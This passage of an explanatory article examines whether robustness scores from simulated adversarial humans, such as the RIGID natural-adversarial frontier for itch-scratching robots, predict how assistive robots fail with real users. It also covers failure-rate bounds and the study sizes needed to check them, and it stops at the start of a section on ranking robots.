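# Do robustness scores from simulated adversarial testing predict how assistive robots perform with real users?

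## Assistive robots, simulated people and robustness scores

Assistive robots physically help people with daily activities such as eating, dressing, washing or scratching an itch. Many are robot arms mounted on a wheelchair, a bedside table or a wheeled base. *Physically Assistive Robots*, a review of the field by Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), cites an estimate that more than one billion people worldwide have a significant disability.

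A robot that presses a tool against someone's skin can injure them, and studies with people are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often develop the control software first in a physics simulation, where a computer model called a simulated human takes the user's place. They can run thousands of trials in a few hours at no risk to anyone. They can also search for the behaviour or room layout that makes the robot perform worst, and summarise the result as a single number, called a robustness score. Experiments are needed to determine whether the simulated failures and the score match what happens with real people, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

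### The itch-scratching task

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source simulator with six caregiving tasks. In the itch-scratching task, a simulated person sits in a wheelchair, and a robot arm holding a small tool has to reach a spot on the person's right arm and scratch it with small movements. The robot is controlled by a policy, in this case a small neural network. Ten times a second, the policy receives the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the angles of the arm's seven joints, the forces at its tip, and the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist. It then outputs a small change for each joint. A trial lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

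Researchers train such a policy by reinforcement learning instead of writing it by hand. After every step, the simulator computes a reward, which rises when the tool is close to the itch and scratches with less than 10 newtons of force (roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar). Fast movements, force applied away from the itch and excessive force near it all reduce the reward. A learning algorithm runs the task 50,000 times and adjusts the network to increase the total reward, so the policy learns to avoid only behaviour that lowers the reward.

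He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, judged that the original reward did not fully capture unwanted behaviour, such as a robot swinging its arm and bumping into the person, so they added a penalty for contact with parts of the body other than the arms. They also hid the itch's location from the robot. The itch is in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and the robot's policy has to infer which as it interacts with the person. Person and robot share one reward, and the robot succeeds if it keeps up meaningful contact with the itch for 25 of the trial's 100 steps. Hiding the itch makes the task a better test of robustness because the robot's next move depends heavily on what the person does, and an unfamiliar motion can send the robot somewhere it should not go.

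### How to make a simulated human

The body is the easier part of a person to simulate. Erickson and colleagues gave each simulated person 40 controllable joints, average male or female proportions, and limits on arm poses that a neural network had learned from recordings of human motion. The simulator also assigns each person one impairment at random: a tremor of up to 20 degrees, muscles with between a quarter and all of their normal strength, or joints with between half and all of their normal range. In each case, a single random number sets the severity.

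Behaviour is harder to simulate. The crudest solution is a simulated person who holds one fixed pose for the whole trial. The alternative is to give the simulated person a policy of its own and train it together with the robot's policy for the same reward. Erickson and colleagues call this co-optimisation. A simulated person trained this way turns their arm over so the robot can reach an itch on the underside. The best-performing robot succeeded at itch scratching in 54% of 100 trials with the motionless person and 68% with the active one.

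However, the active human has practised with one robot, its goals are set by that robot's reward function, and its habits come from the training run rather than from observations of real people. When He and colleagues trained four human-robot pairs with identical settings apart from the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random choices, they got four different styles of human motion. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) tested robots with unfamiliar partners in *Assistax*, a faster simulator modelled on Assistive Gym. They trained 630 simulated partners per task, with varied preferences and disabilities, and then trained robots with only five of them, picked to be unlike the rest. The robots did significantly worse with the other 625 partners, almost entirely because they adapted poorly to new preferences. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers used more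 training partners or drew them at random. All of these partners came from the same simulator, and Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that policies of this kind do not capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) let a real person control the simulated body with a virtual reality headset and two hand controllers. The headset's height above the floor sets the height of the virtual body, and its position and tilt set the pose of the neck and waist. The software estimates a plausible set of joint angles for each arm from the controller's position and orientation. An arm has seven joint angles but a controller supplies only six measurements, so the virtual arm can be slightly out of line with the real one. The robot's policy runs as before, but its data about the person now come from someone who can move freely. The participant sees the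 itch as a blue marker instead of feeling it, and no physical robot touches anyone.

### Searching for failures, and scoring them

One family of stress tests turns the simulated human against the robot. Researchers freeze the robot's policy and train an adversarial human policy, a simulated human whose goal is to make the robot perform badly. Left without limits, such an adversary wins easily and teaches little, since most robots fail if the person may thrash about in ways no person would. He and colleagues therefore define the adversary as the solution of a constrained problem:

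$$\tilde{\pi}_H = \arg\min_{\pi'_H} R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H) \le \delta$$

Here $R(\pi_R, \pi'_H)$ is the expected total reward when the robot's policy $\pi_R$ is paired with the human policy $\pi'_H$. $D$ measures how far that human policy departs from a reference human policy $\pi_H$, and $\delta$ is the departure the test allows. Conversely, naturalness is how closely a simulated person's motion resembles a reference set of motions, as judged by a trained classifier or a statistical distance. The reference motions can come from real people or from another simulated human, so "natural" in this literature means only that a motion resembles the reference set.

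The other family, scenario search, varies the surroundings as well as the person. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) gives the example of a robot that helps to steam vegetables. In a user study, the person always empties the boiling water into a sink beside the stove, so the pot is light and the robot puts it back without trouble. In a home where the stove is far from the sink, the user one day forgets to empty the pot. The robot lifts it, stretches towards the stove, reaches the limit of its motors and drops it. To find such a case beforehand, a program samples the positions of objects and a few settings for the simulated human, runs the scenario in a simulator, and stores the result in a grid. One axis of the grid might be the distance from pot to stove, and the other how rationally the person acts. Each cell keeps only the worst failure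 found so far, and the program uses the stored scenarios as starting points for new ones (a method called a quality diversity algorithm). The search produces a collection of different failures, whereas an adversary trained at one setting of $\delta$ produces only one attack strategy.

A robustness score summarises how badly a robot performs under the hardest simulated conditions a test considers. For example, it could be the lowest reward an adversary achieved. He and colleagues instead draw a curve, the natural-adversarial frontier, which shows the worst robot performance that a simulated human can cause at each level of naturalness. Their score is the area under that curve, and a larger area means a less robust robot. They add that the whole curve is still necessary because the area can hide an isolated weakness in a robot with a good score. Hinckeldey and colleagues use "robustness" to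 mean a robot's average reward with partners it has not met before. This average can be high even if a few of the 625 partners fare very badly.

Any worst-case score also depends on the search used to find the worst case. A better search gives the same robot a worse score.

### Four senses of "predict"

The claim that a simulated test predicts performance with users can mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

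- A simulated failure can happen in reality. The adversary drops an elbow at the wrong moment and the robot hits the person's ribs; someone then does the same in front of the physical robot, and the robot makes the same mistake. Researchers can check this by replay, which means recreating the simulated failure on a physical robot, either with a person who follows the simulated motions or with no person at all. One successful replay settles the matter for that failure.
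- The score bounds the worst that users will see. No user who moves about as naturally as the adversary gets a worse result than the adversary did. A single user can refute such a claim, and no number of users can prove it.
- The score ranks policies as users' results would. Here researchers need several policies and a user study, an experiment in which people interact freely with the robot. With two policies, a score that carried no information at all would still put them in the right order half the time. With five it would do so once in 120 tries.
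- The score gives the failure rate, the share of interactions with real users in which the robot fails. This takes many interactions, and a definition of failure that is the same in the simulator and outside it.

A score can rank robots correctly without predicting how often they fail. Suppose two robots score 0.4 and 0.6, and users see a failure once in 200 sessions with the first and once in 50 with the second. The ranking is right, but neither score is close to the robot's failure rate, and converting the scores into failure rates would require the user data.

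Work on other robots shows what a test of the fourth sense looks like. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a method that edits camera images to forecast how a robot will cope with changes in its surroundings. It distinguishes using the method to choose where to deploy a policy from using it to compare policies. In more than 500 physical trials of two pick-and-place policies, across twelve kinds of change, predicted and real success rates differed on average by 0.1 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. These robots did not assist people. The researchers could also reproduce in the laboratory the changes whose effects they had predicted, which is much harder when the change is in how a person behaves.

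Simulated testing can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a simulated failure that never occurs with users, perhaps because nobody moves as the adversary did. To address this error, He and colleagues introduced naturalness, since a policy may fail under a small contrived change in the person's motion yet cope with large changes of the kind people really make. A miss is a failure that users encounter but the simulation never produced. Misses tend to come from something the simulated human lacks. Erickson and colleagues traced poor results in virtual reality to simulated people who had fixed heights and never bent at the waist. A lack of soft flesh may also cause misses. Assistax uses rigid shapes for speed, whereas *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) gives a bathing robot a simulated person whose body deforms and moves when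 pushed, and reports that task-completion scores can hide contact failures.

A bound can be far too pessimistic and still hold, so no number of false alarms invalidates it, but a single miss beyond the bound does. Either error can distort a ranking if it affects one policy more than another. Misses are also worse for the people involved, because they can lead to someone being hurt, while a false alarm wastes developers' time or leads them to train a robot for behaviour it will never meet.

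### Who counts as a real user

The real person in these studies is sometimes one of the developers. This is useful because a developer knows the policy well and can try hard to break it, as a member of He and colleagues' team did, but such a test provides little evidence about how the robot performs in ordinary use.

Able-bodied volunteers in virtual reality are closer to real users than simulated people are. The eight participants in the study by Erickson, Gu and Kemp were 19 to 24 years old, and the study excluded people with cognitive or visual impairments. Participants moved freely but felt no contact on their skin. Testing volunteers with a physical robot adds real contact and any caution or flinching it causes. In *GenPHRI* (2026), a physical robot scratched and bathed participants using policies trained entirely on simulated bodies, and in one condition participants moved their arms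 while the robot scratched them.

The test least like a simulation is one in which the target user, the person the robot was built for, uses it at home without a researcher's script. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes several studies that approach these conditions. Six people with motor impairments ate a meal with a feeding robot in a cafeteria, a conference room or an office. Another 24 people with a range of impairments tried a robot arm at a trade fair over four days. One man had a mobile robot in his home for several week-long stays. Working with a user for this long reveals factors that few simulations include, such as day-to-day changes in the strength of the user's voice, which affect how well speech technology works.

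Failure rates could be higher or lower with target users than with able-bodied volunteers. A volunteer can lean towards the tool when the robot stops short, or pull an arm away when it comes in too fast. Someone with paralysis can do neither, so an error that ends in a harmless miss with a volunteer may end in a collision with them. But a person who moves very little also makes fewer unexpected movements for the policy to handle. Only studies with target users can show which effect is larger.

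Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues report that only about half of the user studies on physically assistive robots include people from the target community, and fewer than half of the studies that evaluate a finished system do. They attribute this to difficulties with recruitment and transport, and to research timetables too short to arrange either. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of human-robot interaction research more broadly, found that 18.1% of studies reported any information about participants' disability status, and that thirteen deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence.

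## What a worst-case score can say about failure rates

A worst-case score is a maximum over the behaviours a simulated person can show, whereas a failure rate is an average over the behaviours of real users. Let $b$ stand for everything a person does during one interaction, such as where they hold their arm and when they move it. Let $c(\pi_R, b)$ be the harm that results when the robot's policy $\pi_R$ meets behaviour $b$, and count the interaction as a failure if the harm exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The worst-case score $W$ and the failure rate $F_q$ are then

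$$W(\pi_R) = \max_{b \in B} c(\pi_R, b) \qquad\qquad F_q(\pi_R) = \sum_{b} q(b)\, \mathbb{1}[c(\pi_R, b) > \epsilon]$$

Here $B$ is the set of behaviours the test allows, and $q(b)$ is the share of real interactions in which users show behaviour $b$. The last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A score based on the lowest reward works the same way with the sign reversed.

$W$ does not include the shares $q(b)$, so a motion that one user in ten makes affects it no more than an equally harmful motion that one in ten million makes. In $F_q$, a bruise and a broken arm each count as one failure, despite the difference in severity. A robot with a terrible worst case can therefore have any failure rate from zero to 100%, and one that fails 1% of the time can have any worst case above the threshold.

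The one exception is that the failure rate must be zero if $W$ is below the threshold and $B$ contains everything users do. But a search may miss the true maximum. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that testers who observe only a system's inputs and outputs may need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples to prove that it has no failures.

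Their survey covers systems such as cars and aircraft, and it distinguishes finding any failure (falsification) from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Training an adversarial human policy is a form of falsification. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure. In the scenario search that Nikolaidis describes, the share of grid cells that contain a failure is not a failure rate either, because cells for rare and common situations count equally.

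To get a rate, researchers need a model $p(b)$ of how often people show each behaviour. They can then use importance sampling, which saves computing time when failures are rare. They make the simulated person perform a dangerous motion, say, 50 times as often as the model predicts, and count each resulting failure as one-fiftieth of a failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) adds that this kind of estimation also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. However, the result is the failure rate among people who behave as $p$ describes. Corso and colleagues note that testers can build the model from expert knowledge or from data, but for an assistive robot the only model available is often the simulated human itself.

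### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose policy A does harm of 10 on some scale when the user makes a motion that happens in 0.1% of interactions. Policy B does harm of 4, but on motions that happen in 5% of interactions. Both are harmless otherwise. A developer who goes by the worst-case score will choose B, since 4 is less than 10. But over 10,000 interactions, B would fail 500 times and A would fail 10 times.

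Choosing B could still be reasonable if A's failure were harmful enough. With the numbers above, the average harm per interaction is 0.01 for A and 0.2 for B, so A is safer on average. If A's rare failure could kill someone and its harm were 500 on the same scale, A's average would rise to 0.5 and B would be the safer choice despite failing more often. The two averages are equal when A's failure is fifty times as harmful as B's. The developer needs to know both the severity and the frequency of failures, and the worst-case score measures only severity.

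The two rankings are certain to agree only if one policy does at least as well as the other on every behaviour. Researchers can look for this in a simulator by running both policies against the same motions. It does not always hold for learned policies, because a change in training can fix one weakness and create another. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) changed how they trained agents for a cooperative cooking game. The agents' scores on tests of difficult situations rose, while their average reward stayed level or fell.

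### Limiting the adversary to likely behaviour

He and colleagues train an adversary that may depart from a reference human policy by at most $\delta$, which makes its result more informative about averages. A human policy produces a distribution of motions, so this adversary represents the most difficult population of users within $\delta$ of the reference. If the real users are also within $\delta$ and the search has found the true optimum, their average reward cannot be lower than the adversary's.

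It is also possible to calculate how far the failure rate can rise above the rate in simulation. He and colleagues measure distance by the chi-squared divergence, which they estimate with a trained classifier:

$$D = \sum_b p(b) \left( \frac{q(b)}{p(b)} - 1 \right)^2$$

The ratio $q(b)/p(b)$ is how often real users show a behaviour $b$, divided by how often the model predicts it. $D$ is zero when the model is exactly right. If users showed only behaviours that make up half of the model's total probability, and showed each of them twice as often as predicted, $D$ would be 1.

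Write $f(b)$ for the term that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $F_p$ for the failure rate under the model. The difference between the real rate and the model's rate is

$$F_q - F_p = \sum_b p(b) \left( \frac{q(b)}{p(b)} - 1 \right) \big( f(b) - F_p \big)$$

Subtracting $F_p$ inside the sum changes nothing, because $p$ and $q$ both add up to one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of the first bracket is $D$, and that of the second is the variance of failure under the model, $F_p(1 - F_p)$. Therefore

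$$F_q \le F_p + \sqrt{D \, F_p (1 - F_p)}$$

With a simulated failure rate of 1% and $D = 1$, the ceiling is $0.01 + \sqrt{0.0099}$, or about 11%. Other combinations give these ceilings:

| Failure rate under the model | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 1$ | $D = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 11% | 32% |
| 5% | 12% | 27% | 74% |

Because of the square root, making the robot ten times as reliable in simulation lowers the ceiling at $D = 1$ only from 11% to 3.3%. Beyond a certain point, improving the model of the user is more useful than continuing to improve the robot against the old model.

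Real users could reach the 11% ceiling by making the failure-causing motions about eleven times as often as the model predicts, and everything else about 10% less often. The users who show half of the modelled behaviour twice as often also have $D = 1$, but they can at most double the failure rate, to 2%. $D$ depends on the size of the mismatch, not on whether it involves dangerous motions.

These ceilings do not rank policies by how often they fail with real users. A robot with a ceiling of 11% may fail 1% of the time, while one with a ceiling of 3.3% fails 3% of the time. The area under the natural-adversarial frontier does not bound the failure rate either. An adversary's score bounds the users' average failure rate only if the adversary can depart from the reference at least as far as the users do, and the area combines those scores with scores at every other level of naturalness.

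The calculation fails if nobody has checked $p$ against people. When the model assigns zero probability to something users do, the ratio in the formula is infinite, and so is $D$. The simulated people in Erickson and colleagues' early experiments never bent at the waist, so a single user who habitually leans forward would invalidate the bound. A very small probability is almost as bad. If the model assigns a motion a probability of one in a million and users make it in 1% of interactions, $D$ is at least 100. With a simulated failure rate of 1%, the ceiling on the real failure rate is then above 100%.

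He and colleagues took their reference motions from simulated humans, so a small $\delta$ does not show that the adversary moves like a real user. Recording people helps, but rare motions are easy to miss. A motion that occurs in one interaction in 100 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 recordings. The inequality also assumes that the simulator correctly predicts which behaviours lead to failure, so it does not account for errors in the simulator's physics.

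### Enclosing what people are likely to do

Earlier work on robust control, which designs robots to stay safe under any disturbance within stated limits, relies less on the model. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) considers a wheeled robot crossing a room in which a person is walking. The robot can avoid every position the person could reach, which is safe but leads to long detours, or it can rely on a model of where the person is probably going. The model in the paper contained two destinations, and when the person walked straight between them, the robot that relied on the model's exact probabilities collided with the person.

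Their solution uses the model only to rule out unlikely actions. At each moment, the software discards every action with a probability below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. The robot then avoids all the positions a person could reach through those remaining actions. The robot passed the person safely in simulation and in a demonstration with a small wheeled robot and a human participant. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) developed the method further. In its simulations, the predicted region took up about 45% of the area that a person could physically reach.

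According to Bansal and colleagues, the guarantee requires the model to assign a probability above the threshold to every action whose true probability is above it. The model's probabilities can otherwise be quite wrong. This condition is much easier to meet than the requirement that $D$ be small, and researchers can test it by recording people and counting how often they do something the software had discarded as too unlikely. If the threshold is too high, the predicted region becomes too small to be safe.

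The method does not, however, give a failure rate. People sometimes do unlikely things, and an action that is rare at any one moment may be common over a whole interaction. Suppose a person has a 1% chance at each step of doing something whose likelihood is below the threshold, independently of the other steps. Over the 100 steps of an itch-scratching trial, the chance of at least one such action is 63%. Not every such action would cause a failure, but the guarantee no longer applies after the first one.

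### Users who adapt to the robot

People change their behaviour in response to a robot, but $q$ has so far been the same for every robot policy. Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, stress that different people adapt to the same robot in different ways, and that the way one person adapts also changes over time. The average in the failure rate should therefore use a distribution $q_{\pi_R}$ that depends on the policy $\pi_R$.

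Suppose a feeding robot always stops a few centimetres short of the mouth, and its users learn to lean forward. The developers then release a new policy that brings the spoon all the way. Users who still lean forward now push their faces into the spoon. If the developers had tested the new policy on motions recorded before anyone used the robot, they would not have seen this problem. Because users can adapt to the policy they are using, testing two policies on the same recorded motions may not show which one would fail less often in use.

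Deployment also changes who the users are. Knott and colleagues argue that the true distribution of situations is never available in advance, partly because deploying an agent changes the inputs it receives. They also argue that user studies usually miss a long tail of unusual cases. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of interactions with people who can hold still and 20% of interactions with people who have a strong tremor. If the second group accounts for a tenth of use, the overall failure rate is 2.9%. If that share later grows to half, the rate rises to 10.5%, even though the robot hasn't changed.

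If $B$ includes the habits that users will develop, the worst-case score over $B$ remains valid however the mix of users changes, whereas an average has to be measured again.

Parekh and Losey derive a bound that allows for adaptation, as long as it follows a stable pattern across the population. They describe each partner by a rule for changing strategy from one interaction to the next, and assume that the rules of all partners come from one fixed distribution. After the robot has interacted with $N$ partners, its average cost $C_{\text{new}}$ across the whole population satisfies

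$$C_{\text{new}} \le C_{\text{seen}} + \sqrt{\frac{KL + \ln (2\sqrt{N}/\eta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The cost of an interaction runs from 0 to 1, so it could simply be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the average cost with the $N$ partners, and $KL$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training has moved the robot's internal model of its partners from its starting point. The robot must also stop learning before anyone applies the bound.

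The second term is large unless $N$ is large. Even if $KL$ were zero, this term would add 0.49 to the average cost after 10 partners, 0.26 after 40 and 0.06 after 1,000, at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.01 would take around 45,000 partners. Parekh and Losey tested the bound in a simulated game of pursuit around a circle. They trained the robot with 10, 20, 30 or 40 simulated partners and then measured its cost with 1,000 new ones from the same distribution. The cost stayed below the bound, but no human took part in this test.

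They also tested simulated partners from another source. They asked people online how they would evade the robot, grouped the answers into four new rules, and programmed the partners to follow them. All three learning methods they compared performed worse at first. Their own method recovered over 1,000 interactions, but only because the robot kept learning, and the bound does not apply to a robot that is still learning. Few people would put up with hundreds of poor interactions from a robot that feeds or washes them.

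### How many trials a validation study needs

Researchers can get a tighter limit by testing a finished policy with new people and counting failures. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1 - r)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. After 8 trials without a failure, that rate is 31%. Researchers need 59 trials without a failure to show that a robot fails less than 5% of the time, 299 to show that it fails less than 1% of the time, and 2,995 to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

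The trials have to be independent, but repeated trials with the same person are correlated. If eight people each do ten trials and the correlation between one person's trials is 0.3, the 80 trials provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. A perfect result would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 13%. Recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people to do more trials, especially for finding out how well the robot works with different bodies and habits.

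Comparing policies takes still more data. Researchers need about 435 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials of each. Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each participant try both policies, if people who have trouble with one also tend to have trouble with the other. They then need to vary the order, since participants may carry habits from the first policy to the second.

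Testing whether a score ranks policies correctly requires enough policies as well as enough trials, because even a meaningless score can put a few policies in the right order by luck. Four is the smallest number of policies for which this is unlikely, with a chance of one in 24. With five policies, a meaningless score has the same chance of either ranking them perfectly or swapping just one pair of neighbours in the ranking. Researchers also need enough trials to establish the true order. If neighbouring policies are as hard to tell apart as two with failure rates of 5% and 10%, a study of five policies needs about 2,175 trials in total.

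The reversed ranking of policies A and B would be easier to detect because their failure rates, 0.1% and 5%, are far apart. About 160 trials of each would be enough to show that B fails more often. But there is an 85% chance that A's catastrophic failure would not occur in any of its 160 trials. A user study of that size could rank the policies correctly by failure rate and still miss the more dangerous failure, which a search in simulation might have found.

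## Simulated adversaries compared with people in virtual reality

He and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between a robustness score and the behaviour of real people. They developed RIGID (Robustness via Generative Natural-Adversarial Optimization), a method for drawing the natural-adversarial frontier of a robot policy, and applied it to simulated robots that scratch an itch. They then had nine people interact with two of these robots in virtual reality, and checked whether anyone's movements fell outside the frontier. In the abstract of the published paper, they report evidence that the resulting measure of robustness is "predictive of deployment performance".

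On the project's website, He and colleagues use two failures to explain why a single worst case was not enough for them. In one, the simulated person hides the itchy arm and the robot fails, but real users are unlikely to do this and developers can guard against it. In the other, a small jerk of the arm sends the robot spinning and flailing. They consider the jerk far more serious because it could easily happen in daily use. An adversarial search that only minimizes the robot's reward does not favor finding the jerk over finding the hidden arm.

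### How RIGID draws the frontier

He and colleagues first train a simulated person and a robot together. They then freeze the person's policy and train a new robot policy to assist that person, which it does with a success rate of nearly 100%. They also record 40 trials of this person with the robot, about ten minutes of movement in all, as the reference set for judging naturalness.

A neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the reference set from the adversary's trials. Training pushes its output towards −1 for the reference trials and +1 for the adversary's. An adversary's naturalness is the share of its behaviour that gets an output below zero, meaning the discriminator classifies it as the original simulated person's.

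The adversary's training objective combines the robot's reward with the distance from the reference:

$$\tilde{\pi}_H = \arg\max_{\pi'_H} \left[ -R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H) \right]$$

The first term is large when the robot does badly. The second penalizes motion unlike the reference, and the weight $\lambda$ sets its strength. When $\lambda$ is zero, the adversary moves in whatever way hurts the robot's performance most. When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary imitates the reference and the robot does well. The adversary and the discriminator take turns learning, so the discriminator improves at telling the adversary's motion from the reference as the adversary improves at imitating it.

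Suppose an adversary has three options. Hiding the arm lowers the robot's reward by 12 points and has a divergence of 10, jerking the arm lowers it by 9 with a divergence of 2, and cooperating lowers it by 2 with no divergence. The adversary hides its arm if $\lambda$ is below 0.375, jerks it if $\lambda$ is between 0.375 and 3.5, and cooperates if $\lambda$ is higher. A small change in $\lambda$ can therefore cause an abrupt change in behaviour, and He and colleagues often saw naturalness jump in this way.

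Because of these jumps, RIGID chooses the weights $\lambda$ in rounds. It first tries six values between 0.00001 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. In each later round, it tries six more in the interval where naturalness changed the most. Three rounds with three random seeds give 54 adversaries, each trained from scratch for about half a million simulated time steps. One training run takes 12 hours on one processor core, so a full frontier takes 648 core hours, or about 20 hours on a 32-core machine.

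The method works only if a simulated person can learn the task by reinforcement learning, which is difficult when rewards are rare. He and colleagues recommend that anyone applying RIGID to a new task first check that an adversary with $\lambda = 0$ can make the robot fail and that one with a very large $\lambda$ stays close to the reference. They also suggest saving computation by fine-tuning a single adversary for each value of $\lambda$ instead of training all 54 separately.

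### From a curve to a score

Each adversary is a point on a graph, with naturalness on the horizontal axis and the robot's loss on the vertical axis. The loss is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, rescaled so that losses of 200 or less become 0 and losses of 1,400 or more become 1. He and colleagues chose these limits by performing natural and harmful motions themselves in virtual reality and looking at the average losses. The frontier joins the outermost points, and the robustness score is the area under it.

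Since both axes run from 0 to 1, the area is roughly the average height of the frontier. A score of 0.63 means the adversaries raised the robot's loss to about 956 on average across all levels of naturalness. According to He and colleagues, the ideal frontier drops sharply, so that only very unnatural motions cause failures.

The area gives every level of naturalness the same weight, although users' movements are not spread evenly across those levels. Suppose one developer improves how a robot copes with bizarre movements, lowering the frontier from 0.9 to 0.5 wherever naturalness is below 0.3. The area falls by 0.12. Another developer lowers the frontier from 0.4 to 0.1 where naturalness is above 0.8, and the area falls by only 0.06. If most users move much like the reference, they will notice only the second improvement, even though it changes the score less. He and colleagues found abundant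 failures at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8, but the area does not show where failures occur.

### Nine people in virtual reality

The two robots in the virtual reality study learned by standard reinforcement learning, and their training differed only in the random seed. The first participants were eight novices who had never interacted with the robot in virtual reality. The researchers explained the task, showed them three successful trials with the original simulated person, and then asked them to perform similar movements in their own way.

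One of the researchers then acted as an expert adversary and tried to make the robots collide with the simulated body. The team intended this to approximate what might happen with a wider range of users over a longer period. The expert made the robots fail, but the project's website says the failures tended to be exaggerated and unnatural.

All the trajectories from the novices and the expert fell inside the frontier, meaning that for each one RIGID had found an adversary at least as natural and at least as damaging. He and colleagues conclude that RIGID is more effective than manual effort at finding unusual failures. This is plausible, since RIGID used more than 300,000 simulated trials to draw each frontier, far more than a person could attempt.

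The result also supports, but only weakly, the claim that the score bounds the worst that users will see. None of the eight novices went outside the frontier, but even if they were a random sample of users, that would be compatible with up to 31% of users going outside it. The novices had also just watched the reference movements and been told to do something similar, so they were less likely to move in ways that RIGID had not considered. Someone who has used a robot for months might reach for a glass or turn to talk to a visitor while the robot is scratching.

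Rescaling the robot's loss also makes the test easier to pass. The scale's upper limit came from the average loss in deliberately harmful motions in virtual reality, and any larger loss counts as 1. Where the frontier reaches 1, no person's result can be above it, however large the robot's loss.

In virtual reality, the robot arm, the body it touches and the contact forces all come from the same simulator in which the adversaries trained. If the simulator incorrectly models how a real arm gives way under pressure, the frontier and the participants' results will share that error and still agree. The study used no physical robot and included none of the robot's intended users.

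He and colleagues call a frontier exhaustive if it encloses all the failures a person could produce. They repeated their search on the same two robots with a different measure of naturalness, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of movements statistically and needs no discriminator. The new search did worse in some cases but found failures that the original had missed. These failures may still have been inside the original frontier, but they show that a single search does not find everything, which is a reason for some caution about calling a frontier exhaustive. He and colleagues suggest that combining several measures may work better than using one.

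A frontier can also be far from the users it encloses. If users fall 0.1 below the frontier for one robot and 0.5 below it for another, comparing the frontiers will not reliably show which robot performs better with users.

The study provides less evidence about whether a particular simulated failure can happen in reality. The expert simply extended an arm and sent one robot into an unstable spin, much like the spinning that RIGID's adversaries had caused with a small jerk. This shows that a person in virtual reality can provoke a similar failure, but confirming a failure found by RIGID would require replaying it on a physical robot.

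### What counts as natural

The frontier is useful only if naturalness means roughly "what a user might do". He and colleagues asked 15 novices to compare movements by RIGID's adversaries with movements by the virtual reality participants, in pairs that the discriminator had scored as similarly natural. The novices saw a reference movement beside a still image from each trial, and chose the image that matched the reference more closely. The novices saw no large difference between the adversaries and the participants.

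In a smaller study, five novices looked at 30 pairs of trials in which the robot did about equally badly but the naturalness scores differed by more than 0.3. They rated each trial from 0 to 7 on how closely it resembled the reference. The trials with higher naturalness scores got higher ratings.

These results suggest that the discriminator and human raters agree about what resembles the reference, but the reference was a simulated person, so they don't show that it resembles real users. Still images also leave out speed and timing, so an arm's position can look ordinary in each image even if no person would move that way.

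The discriminator has a similar weakness, which He and colleagues acknowledge. It evaluates each moment separately, with no memory of earlier ones, so the failures that RIGID finds depend mostly on where the person's body is, not on how the movement unfolds. They expect that a discriminator with memory would reveal subtler failures but make training harder. Such a failure might occur when a user starts to withdraw an arm, changes their mind and puts it back just as the robot is adjusting to the withdrawal.

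What the discriminator observes could also affect the results. In their instructions for new tasks, He and colleagues write that robot poses, velocities and contact forces are the features that define naturalness in itch scratching. The robot nearly always succeeded in the reference trials, so if it hits someone, its pose and the contact force will both look unusual, and the discriminator may classify the trial as unnatural even though the person did nothing odd. The trial would then appear further left on the graph, where the frontier is usually higher and developers are inclined to ignore failures.

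The reference for naturalness can also differ between robots. In an appendix, He and colleagues show further frontiers for robots that trained with different simulated people, so naturalness means resemblance to a different person for each robot. A user who tends to keep their elbow raised might be natural by one robot's standard and unnatural by another's, so equal areas would not mean that the two robots are equally safe for that user.

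He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of naturalness is only as good as the simulated people behind it. They reply that RIGID does not require a simulated reference. Researchers could record people working with a robot or a human caregiver and train the discriminator on those recordings. They add that many assistive tasks have a standard way of proceeding, such as extending an arm to put on a sleeve, which makes it reasonable to define naturalness as closeness to a reference. This is a good argument for the method, but it does not make up for the data missing from the existing results. Someone with a stiff shoulder may also be unable to put on a sleeve in the standard way, and people with stiff shoulders are among those most likely to need the robot.

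### Ranking robots

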